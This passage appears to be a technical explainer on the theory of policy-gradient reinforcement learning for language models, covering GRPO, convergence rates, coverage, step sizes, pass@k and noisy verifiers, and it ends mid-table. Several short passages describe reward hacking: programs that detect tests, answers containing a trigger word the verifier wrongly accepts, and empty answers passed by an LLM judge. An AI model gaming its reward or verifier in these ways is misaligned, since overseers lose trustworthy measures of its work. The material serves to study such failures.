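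With more than two actions, c depends on the whole course of training as well as on the starting policy. In one example, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training comes close to the best policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. The second-best action is then five times as likely as the best one, so its parameter initially rises over four times as fast. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is about 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a small probability, so its parameter rises slowly.

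The tabular assumption makes these rates useless as predictions for language models. From a uniform start over K actions, the bound is 5K²/t, and K would be the number of possible answers. The problem isn't just a loose bound. Suppose a success rate p is spread evenly over m right answers and the rest over n wrong ones, each with its own parameter. Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(1/m + 1/n)

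Learning is a million times slower with a million answers of each kind than with one of each. Language models can learn at a useful speed only because their answers share parameters, so learning from one right answer makes similar answers more likely.

A common modification adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, to keep the policy from concentrating on one answer too early. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to one proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward, instead of the best one. With τ = 0.2, this target policy gives the right answer 99.3% of the time if there is one wrong answer, but only about 0.015% of the time if there are a million.

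### When convergence takes exponentially long

A 1/t rate can hide a constant so large that the guarantee has no practical value. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems where this happens under otherwise favourable conditions. Gradients are exact, the policy starts out uniform, training starts equally often in every state, and no state has more than three actions. Even so, getting the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

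(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in how far ahead the agent looks.

The slowness builds up along a chain of states. A state's best action pays off only if the policy also acts well in the states that follow. Until the policy has learned to do so, the action looks worse than the alternatives and training lowers its probability. When it becomes the better choice, training has to raise its probability from a very small value. Li and colleagues show that the number of training steps a state needs is at least roughly the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods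 in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, gives the same intuitive reason, that the best action's probability gets close to zero.

This construction is a worst case, and nobody has shown that language models face anything as extreme, but a milder version is easy to imagine. A model may have a sound method of proof that it can't yet carry out and a shortcut that sometimes works. Training will at first favour the shortcut, so the model will try the sound method less often and learn it more slowly.

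The *natural policy gradient* avoids the exponential wait in theory. It rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For tabular softmax policies, each step multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that depends only on its advantage, and then renormalizes:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)·exp(ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ))

Agarwal and colleagues prove that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps are enough to reduce the shortfall to ε, however many states and actions there are. With γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.07, that is about 32,000 steps. In the two-answer example, the odds of success grow by a constant factor per step, so getting from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes 9.2 units of time instead of 10,017.

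Li and colleagues see this contrast as one reason PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms related to the natural gradient, work better than the plain policy gradient. But the fast rate assumes that the advantage of every action is known, including actions the policy has never tried. A model that has not yet sampled a right answer cannot estimate that answer's advantage.

### What a rare right answer costs

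A model with a coverage of one in 10,000 needs 10,000 samples on average to get its first right answer to a prompt, or ten million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. It needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. A batch of 100 samples has a 99% chance of containing no right answers. All the rewards in such a batch are 0, so the estimated gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

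Training also needs more than one right answer. Suppose it updates θ after every sample with a step size of 0.1. Reaching a success rate of one half then takes roughly 100 right answers and 100,000 samples, with most of the samples near the start. A step size ten times larger reduces the total to about 16,000 samples but doesn't shorten the wait for the first right answer.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this cost. They let the algorithm choose which answers to send for scoring, and they count scored answers separately from sampled ones. The aim is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If π* is the policy that does this, their coverage coefficient is

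C = max over x and y of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

If π* always gives the right answer and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000.

Poor coverage does not necessarily increase the number of answers that must be scored. Some algorithms deliberately search for informative answers, and the number of scores they require depends on the number of features that describe an answer, not on C. This matters when scores come from human experts or slow experiments. However, these algorithms have no known efficient implementation, and Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must still depend on coverage. When rewards have a range of 1 and the number of features is large enough, any algorithm in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of C and e^(1/(2β)).

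The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among many. An algorithm can find it by sampling from the reference policy about C times. It can also search for parameter settings that make the answer common, but in a space with many dimensions almost none do.

The term in β doesn't overcome the difficulty of hard problems. With β = 0.2, an answer can become at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under π* as under the reference policy. An answer that starts at one in 10,000 therefore reaches at most about 1.5% under π*, the best policy under the penalty, and the search is easier only because this target is so low.

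Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and draws a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C. It samples many pairs of answers from the reference policy and asks for scores only when a pair differs in a way that the scored pairs don't yet cover. It then fits a reward model, samples from the reference policy again, and is more likely to keep answers with high predicted rewards, ignoring predictions where it has too little scored data. Most of the extra computation happens at sampling time. Foster and colleagues prove that methods that only change the training objective and explore with the trained policies cannot achieve the same combination of few scores and polynomial computation.

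Exploring one step at a time can help much more. If an answer has four steps, each with probability 1/10, the whole answer has probability 1/10,000, but no single step is rare. Under a further assumption about the form of π*, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole answers with a token-level version that can be far smaller.

All these results concern policies that reweight the reference policy using a fixed set of features, similar to a network in which only the last layer trains. The hard case also has just one prompt. In practice, a model trains on many prompts, and training on easier ones may make correct answers to a hard one more likely before the model ever solves it.

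### Measuring coverage before training

Developers usually track pretraining by its cross-entropy loss, which can be a poor guide to how often a model will find right answers when it gets many attempts. Suppose ten prompts have one right answer each. Model A gives the right answer to every prompt with probability 1/20. Model B always answers nine prompts correctly but answers the tenth correctly only once in a million attempts. The average of −ln π over the right answers is 3.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so B has the better loss. But with 100 attempts per prompt, A solves 99.4% of the prompts on average, while B solves about 90%.

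Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, capture this difference with a *coverage profile*. For a target policy π and a model π̂, it is

Cov_N = P[π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N], with y from π

The coverage profile is the share of the target's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the target is. For N = 100, it is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the model's, so it can be low even when a few ratios are very large. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this method to work.

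In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the success of best-of-N much better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to sample from. This is partly because the KL divergence of whole answers grows with their length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length in these experiments. Developers can't compute the coverage profile exactly, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data, but the paper gives tournament-style comparisons that select checkpoints with good coverage.

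The evidence that coverage is necessary is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. Chen and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning is thought to need some form of it. The 1/p₀ wait in the two-answer example supports this, since a prompt that the model answers correctly once in a million attempts contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

### How large a step can be

Larger steps would speed up learning, but they can also destroy what the model has already learned. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) derive limits on the step size for right-or-wrong rewards. Their theory extends beyond tabular policies to any policy whose log-probabilities have bounded, smoothly changing gradients.

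For a given prompt, let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π over right answers and g⁻ the average over wrong ones. Differentiating the probability of success gives ∇J = J·g⁺. Differentiating the probability of failure gives ∇J = −(1 − J)·g⁻. Solving for g⁺ and g⁻ and subtracting gives

∇J = J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻)

The difference g⁺ − g⁻ is the *gradient gap*, which equals the gradient of the log-odds, ln(J/(1 − J)). The policy gradient points in the same direction but is multiplied by J(1 − J), so it shrinks when success is very rare or very common. In the two-answer example, the gap is (1 − p) − (−p) = 1 at every success rate p. A step of fixed length therefore raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, while the plain policy gradient takes shorter steps as p approaches 0 or 1.

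Suppose each update moves the parameters by η in a direction w of length at most 1, and let Δμ be the component of the gradient gap along w. Let G be the largest possible length of ∇log π for a whole answer, and L the fastest rate at which it can change with θ. Suk and Duan show that one step changes the log-odds by Δμ·η, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η². If Δμ is positive and

η ≤ Δμ/(2(L + 8G²))

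the error is at most half of the gain, so the log-odds rise by at least Δμ·η/2. (A further cap, η ≤ 1/(2√L), also applies.) If Δμ stays above some positive value, the failure rate then falls exponentially. In the two-answer example, with G = 1 and L = 1/4, the condition allows η = 0.06 and guarantees that p goes from 1% to 99% within 307 steps. It actually takes 154.

The success rate levels off below 100% if the sum of Δμ·η over all steps is finite and the sum of the squared step sizes is small enough. This can happen because the updates stop aligning with the gradient gap or the steps shrink too quickly.

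Overshooting can happen only when answers share parameters. Suppose raising one parameter by η multiplies the weight of every right answer by e^η, the weight of half the wrong answers by e^(10η), and the weight of the other half by e^(−10η). The right answers' log-weights rise while the wrong answers' stay the same on average, so the gradient of the success rate is positive. If the success rate starts at 0.2, a step of η = 0.01 raises it to 0.201, but a step of η = 0.1 lowers it to 0.152, because one half of the wrong answers gains far more weight than the other half loses.

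Suk and Duan prove that the success rate can fall at every update even when the updates always point in a helpful direction. In the problem they construct, this happens with constant step sizes of at least 60Δμ/(L + G²), up to a cap, and the success rate approaches zero. The threshold, which they describe as sharp, is sharp only in its scaling. The step size at which they prove collapse is more than 500 times the one at which they prove convergence, and the theory does not establish what happens in between.

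### Answer length and success rate

The length of ∇log π for a whole answer can grow with the number of tokens, so the safe step size shrinks as answers get longer. Working token by token, Suk and Duan obtain a condition that simplifies, when curvature is small, to

η ≲ Δμ·(1 − J)/T

where T is the typical answer length. Doubling the length halves the safe step. A matching collapse result shows that the dependence on length is unavoidable in the worst case, which may explain why dividing updates by answer length makes training more stable in practice.

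The condition also requires steps to be ten times smaller at 99% success than at 90%. The evidence for this requirement is weaker, because the factor 1 − J appears only in the condition for guaranteed convergence and not in the collapse result. Training with GRPO, a popular method covered in the next section, often levels off below 100% success. Suk and Duan hypothesize that this happens because GRPO's steps shrink more slowly than 1 − J as success approaches 100%.

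The first test of the theory used a bandit problem with 100 possible actions, one of them right for each context. A context is a list of ten numbers that plays the role of a prompt, and all contexts share parameters. Training used exact gradients, on contexts where the success rate was between 0.2 and 0.8. Across 500 randomly chosen contexts, success followed a logistic curve in the accumulated value of Δμ·η, as the theory predicts. Success rates improved exponentially fast on some contexts and hardly at all on others.

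The researchers then trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school to competition level. Accuracy rose with accumulated alignment in a similar way on all three. This is modest support for their theory, because accumulated alignment can only go up and so would rise alongside accuracy in any successful run. They also estimated it from the size of the gradient, using a formula from the same theory. The comparison doesn't test where training collapses.

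### Higher reward, the best policy and new prompts

A developer needs evidence beyond a rising training reward to conclude that the model is approaching the best policy, or that it has learned something it will apply elsewhere.

The easiest property to guarantee is that the expected reward never falls if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. With sampled gradients, this holds only on average, and an unlucky batch can lower the expected reward.

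Reaching the best policy also requires that good outputs keep enough probability to be learned from. In Mei and colleagues' three-action example, the expected reward climbs close to 0.9 and then barely changes for thousands of steps, which would look like convergence on a training curve. A flat curve can mean that the policy is nearly optimal, is stuck near a second-best action, or almost never produces the outputs that would earn more.

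A policy can be optimal under the reward without solving the intended task. If a test suite also accepts programs that merely detect the tests, those programs earn the same reward as genuine solutions. Exact rejection sampling preserves the odds between the two kinds of program, but the tabular policy gradient does not, because it raises each accepted output's parameter in proportion to that output's current probability. If there is one program of each kind, with starting probabilities of 0.16 and 0.04, the probability of the initially more likely one converges to 1. When that program is the one that detects the tests, the probability of the genuine solution falls toward 0 while the reward rises to its maximum.

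None of the convergence theorems show that a model will do well on prompts it did not train on. In a tabular policy, each prompt has its own parameters, so training on one prompt doesn't change the policy on the others. Mei and colleagues use this to show that gradient ascent can converge to a policy that is perfect in the states where training starts and arbitrarily poor in the rest. When prompts share parameters, training on some can improve or worsen performance on others. In Suk and Duan's bandit experiment, the contexts that improved fastest had gradient gaps that aligned with the updates about as well as the training contexts' gaps did.

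## Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards: an equation for the success rate

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier scores every answer 1 or 0. Many researchers do this training with an algorithm called GRPO. The success rate p on a prompt determines the whole distribution of rewards, which has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). This makes it possible to write an equation for how p changes from one round of training to the next.

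### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The developers of the DeepSeek language models introduced it in 2024 and used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, it goes through five steps:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current policy, typically 8 or 16.
2. Score each answer 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
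4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. Update the parameters to raise the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage, with a penalty of β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) for moving away from the reference policy.

PPO trains a second network to predict the average reward. GRPO avoids that cost by using the group's own mean.

In a large group, a share p of the answers is right, so only two advantages are possible:

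right answers: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answers: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.2, each right answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. At p = 0.8, these become +0.5 and −2. The rarer outcome gets the larger weight. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning on hard prompts. For the two-answer example, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a speed of (p(1 − p))^(3/2), compared with p²(1 − p)² for the plain policy gradient. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes about 20 units of time instead of 108. But the formula assumes very large groups. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small p is, whereas the formula would give it 100 at p = 0.0001.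 The division also doesn't shorten the wait for the first right answer.

### The success-rate recursion

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treats each round of GRPO as an optimization problem with an exact solution. The previous policy's success rate, p_{n−1}, sets the two advantages. The new policy then maximizes

E[A(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y from π

where A(y) is the advantage of answer y. The solution is π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(A(y)/β). It multiplies the probability of every right answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so the odds of success become

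p_n/(1 − p_n) = [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] · exp(gap/β)

Here "gap" is the difference between the two advantages. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the gap

[(1 − p_{n−1}) + p_{n−1}]/√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε) = 1/√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε)

Solving for p_n gives Mroueh's recursion:

p_n = 1/(1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref)·exp(−1/(β√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε))))

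With p_ref = 0.2, β = 1 and a negligible ε, the first standard deviation is 0.4, so the gap is 2.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25·e^2.5, or about 3.05, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.75. The standard deviation is then about 0.43, so the gap shrinks to 2.32. The next round starts again from the reference odds of 0.25, because the previous policy enters the formula only through its success rate. The success rate falls to 0.72, then to 0.70 and 0.69, and settles near 0.68.

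The back-and-forth comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. If the objective used the raw 0-or-1 reward, the odds would rise by a factor of e^(1/β) and stay there, giving a success rate of 0.40 in this example. The standard deviation is never more than 1/2, so the gap between the normalized rewards for right and wrong answers is at least 2 when ε is negligible. GRPO therefore behaves as though β were at most half its nominal value.

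A fixed point is a success rate p* that the recursion leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that any fixed point lies above p_ref when p_ref is between 0 and 1. The exponential in the recursion is less than 1, so the denominator is less than 1 + (1 − p_ref)/p_ref, which equals 1/p_ref. Hence p_n > p_ref after every round, not only in the limit. The success rate can still fall from one round to the next, as in the example, where the second round lowers it from 0.75 to 0.72.

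Convergence depends on the slope of the recursion at p*, which for negligible ε is

(2p* − 1)/(2β√(p*(1 − p*)))

If the slope lies between −1 and 1, the sequence converges to p* from any starting point close enough to it. In the example the slope is 0.39, so once the sequence is near p*, each round removes about 60% of the remaining distance.

A stronger penalty can prevent convergence, as Mroueh finds for β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001. With his ε of 0.00001, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15% and then up to 14%. The fixed point is about 0.9%, but it is unstable because the slope there is −1.06. There can also be several fixed points. The example with p_ref = 0.2 has a second fixed point near 0.93, which is unstable, and a third extremely close to 1, so a run whose success rate rose above the second would continue towards the third.

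### What the recursion leaves out

The recursion omits *clipping*, which GRPO takes from PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to make a right answer much more likely, or a wrong one much less likely, than it was under the policy that produced it. If the ratio of new to old probability has the common limits of 1.2 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, the exact optimum for the first round of the example would be a success rate of 0.29 instead of 0.75. With clipping, it therefore takes many rounds to make the improvement that the recursion makes in one.

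The recursion also assumes that each round finds the best of all possible distributions, but a real network takes a few gradient steps on a finite sample. Mroueh proves that the success rate ends up close to p* if the resulting errors stay small in total, but nothing guarantees that they do.

He trained a language model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with β = 0.1. At that value the recursion multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, or about 485 million, so even a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts should end up with a success rate above 99%. After one pass through the training problems, the average success rate on the test problems had risen, as the recursion predicted, but only from 21% to 37.5%.

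The recursion also assumes that training on one prompt does not change the success rate on any other. Under this assumption, the success rate on the test problems would not have improved, because the model never trained on them. It improved because the model uses the same parameters for the training and test problems.

The formula implies that the success rate on a prompt with p_ref = 0 never improves, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor leaves them at zero. In Mroueh's experiment, success rates that started at zero barely changed. But he estimated these rates from 50 samples, and a problem with a true rate of 1% has a 61% chance of yielding no right answers in 50 attempts.

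A language model's success rate is rarely exactly zero, so in practice learning depends on whether right answers turn up during training. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight answers, fewer than 1% of groups contain a right answer.

### Does training add new abilities?

If RLVR only amplifies what the base model (the model before this training) can already do, the base model should be able to match the trained one given enough attempts. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. For a single problem, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample is right.

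*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 samples each. Some comparisons went up to 1,024 samples. For the hardest problems of a 2024 competition, the researchers found correct reasoning among 2,048 samples from the base model.

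A model with that many attempts can also guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on GSM8K. The base model gave at least one sound chain of reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On the 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. By contrast, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning) raised pass@k at every k.

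Mroueh's recursion predicts the improvement in pass@1 but cannot explain the drop in pass@k at large k. It puts every prompt's success rate above p_ref, which would raise pass@k for every k. The success rate on a problem can fall below p_ref only through something the recursion omits, such as finite group sizes or interference between prompts.

Losing variety among the right answers to one problem doesn't by itself lower pass@k on that problem, because pass@k depends only on their total probability. It could still hurt performance on other problems if the model drops a method that it needed for them. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's small steps carry this risk, because they favour the most common right answer, as the tabular policy gradient does. The exact optimum in Mroueh's recursion would not carry this risk.

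The fall in pass@k may also hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 but less than a trillionth at p = 1/8. If the model already gets at least one in eight samples right on a problem, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still changes the model.

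They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Updating only on problems with no successes in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

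GRPO would learn nothing from groups with no right answers. The researchers scored wrong answers −1 without subtracting the mean, so each update made the sampled wrong answers less likely. Because ∇log π averages to zero over all answers, the average push towards right answers is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method therefore also fails at p = 0, but when p is small but positive, it can learn from groups with no right answers.

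They then developed a method that gives more weight to problems with few successes. The table compares its pass@256 with that of the ordinary policy gradient.

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary policy gradient | Weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

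The weighted method avoids most of the damage, but there is little evidence here that it solves problems the base model can't. The only large gain is on AIME 2025, and it amounts to three problems out of 30. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on average, has a 77% chance of getting no right answers in 256 attempts. Training may therefore have made a rare success common on some of the newly solvable problems, as the recursion would predict.

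Longer training has given mixed results. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project reported continued expansion on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar types of task, but plateaus on others. In the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 15 further passes over the same problems lowered pass@256, so the length of training alone can't determine the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This would be possible if practice on easier problems produced the first successes on harder ones.

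*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) looks for the causes. It finds that training leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget easy ones. The model forgets little on unfamiliar tasks, so pass@k can rise, but in heavily trained domains the forgetting hides the gains.

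*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that accuracy with one sample can rise even when the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could. Its proposed remedy helps mostly by keeping those problems solvable, although the evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines arithmetic and attributes the gains to a change in the distribution of outputs, not to a change in how the model internally represents reasoning errors.

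These findings support amplification as the main effect of the training recipes tested and show that the accompanying loss of solvable problems is at least partly avoidable. They don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, because the comparisons by Yue and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and much of the later evidence comes from smaller models and from mathematics.

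### Selecting a way of reasoning

Amplification can also act on whole strategies. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, divide answering into two stages. The model first picks a reasoning pattern r, such as checking each step as it goes, with probability π(r). It then gives a right answer with probability s(r). If training changes π(r) but not s(r), the best policy under a KL penalty is

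π(r) ∝ π_ref(r)·e^(s(r)/β)

With β = 0.001, which the paper gives as a typical value, if one pattern succeeds one percentage point more often than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The overall success rate can't rise above that of the best pattern, a limit that Mroueh's recursion doesn't have.

To test this, they sorted models' answers to number puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems into patterns. They measured each pattern's success rate by having the models continue partly written answers. After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes hardly changed. A later version of the paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, adds that training mainly changes a small set of critical tokens. Assuming that success rates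 stay fixed is still a simplification, because they were only sometimes nearly constant. A language model also did much of the sorting into patterns.

The speed of selection depends on the starting model. With plain policy gradient, no KL penalty and a separate parameter for each pattern, a pattern's parameter rises only if its success rate is above p, the overall success rate. If p already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, only the best pattern's parameter rises. The combined share of the others then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/t.

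Progress can be much slower if the second-best pattern is also above average, for the same reason as in Mei and colleagues' three-action example. Chen, Li and Zou's bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's initial share shrinks. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that use the best pattern can shorten this stage by raising that share first.

The best pattern here is the one that passes the verifier most often. If programs that merely detect the tests pass slightly more often than genuine solutions, the theory predicts that training will eventually select them, even if the model rarely wrote them at first.

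### When the verifier makes random mistakes

Suppose the verifier passes right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and that its mistakes are otherwise random. A right answer then earns J = a − b more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation σ of the noisy rewards, so in the two-answer example Rad and colleagues obtain

dp/dt = (J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

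where σ² = q(1 − q) and q = b + Jp is the share of answers that pass.

The success rate rises towards 1 if a exceeds b and falls towards 0 if b exceeds a. At the threshold between the two, J = 0, it only drifts with sampling noise. Rejection sampling has the same threshold, since it multiplies the odds of success by a/b. Above the threshold, noise affects "rate, not fate", as Rad and colleagues put it, meaning that it changes how long training takes but not the success rate it ends at.

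*Checking the Checkers* tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

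The equation can explain why accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 20 units of time with a perfect verifier. If the verifier rejects 30% of right answers and makes no other mistakes, it takes about 24. If it instead accepts 30% of wrong answers, it takes about 72, although J is 0.7 in both cases. When the verifier accepts wrong answers and success is rare, almost all the passing answers are wrong. They raise the standard deviation, which removes the extra weight that GRPO would otherwise give to rare right answers. In a run of fixed length, slower learning means a lower final accuracy.

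A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can replace each reward r with (r − b)/(a − b), which makes the average reward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops an unbiased correction of this kind and another that needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. Both helped in the paper's experiments, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

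A positive J does not guarantee success in practice. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards flipped on 30% of questions, where J is 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark even with 40% flipped, close to the 76% it reached without noise.

Verifier errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment that the review describes, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

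J can change sign during such a run. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is rare at first, J starts close to 0.6. Once more than 86% of the wrong answers contain it, b exceeds a and J becomes negative. In another experiment in the review, which used a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

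## How reward on some inputs changes a network's behaviour on others

The success-rate recursion and the tabular convergence theorems treat each prompt separately, so they can't explain why training on some mathematics problems raised accuracy on others in Mroueh's experiment. Explaining it requires a model in which prompts share parameters.

A simple example is a model with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Describe each prompt x by a list of features φ(x), and let θ·φ(x) be the log-odds of "yes". If "yes" is right on prompt x and the model gives it with probability p, a policy gradient step of size η adds ηp(1 − p)φ(x) to θ. At another prompt x′, the log-odds of "yes" then rise by

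ηp(1 − p) φ(x)·φ(x′)

A tabular policy gives every prompt its own feature, so the inner product is zero and training on x does not change the output on x′. Suppose instead that the inner product is 0.6, η is 1, and the model answers "yes" 20% of the time on both prompts. One step on x then raises the probability of "yes" on x′ to 21.6%, which improves accuracy on x′ if "yes" is also right there and reduces it if "no" is. A function like φ(x)·φ(x′), which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output at another, is called a *kernel*.

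### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, solve a model in which the learner never sees the same input twice, so everything it learns has to transfer to new inputs. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of D input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights w* that define the right decision for every input. Another, the student, has weights w and is the policy.

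In each episode the student receives T random inputs x₁, …, x_T and makes a decision yₜ on each. In the basic version it earns a reward only if all T decisions match the teacher's, and it never finds out which decisions were wrong. After the episode, the weights change by

Δw = (η/(T√D)) · G · (y₁x₁ + … + y_T x_T)

where G is the reward. A rewarded episode makes the student more likely to repeat its decisions on similar inputs. The rule resembles REINFORCE but isn't identical to it, because a student that always outputs the sign of a sum has no useful gradient. Patel and colleagues replace that gradient with a simpler one, and their simulations with the exact REINFORCE update gave qualitatively similar learning curves.

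The student has D weights, but only two numbers matter for its performance:

R = w·w*/D and Q = w·w/D

R measures how far the student's weights point along the teacher's, and Q measures their length. With the teacher's length set to 1, the ratio ρ = R/√Q is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. The student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their dividing planes, so the probability of a right decision on a new input is

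P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

An untrained student has ρ near 0 and P near 1/2. A perfect one has ρ = 1 and P = 1.

Each episode changes R and Q by an amount of order 1/D, and part of that change is noise. When D is large, thousands of episodes pass before R and Q change noticeably, and by then the noise has averaged out. The random path of D weights therefore reduces to a pair of ordinary differential equations. Time in them is α, the number of episodes divided by D. Without penalties, the equation for R is

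dR/dα = η(1 + ρ)P^(T−1)/√(2π)

A right decision is rewarded only if the other T − 1 decisions in the episode are also right, and the factor P^(T−1) is the probability that they are. At the start this factor is 1/2^(T−1), so each additional decision halves the initial speed of learning.

For their main example, Patel and colleagues chose T = 12, D = 900 and η = 1. Simulated students closely followed the solution of the equations, and their expected reward stayed on a long plateau before rising rapidly. Such plateaus do not occur when a perceptron learns from labelled examples. The table gives a solution for the same settings but holds the student's length at Q = 1, a simplification Patel and colleagues also use for some results.

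| Alignment ρ | One decision right | All 12 right | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% | 0 |
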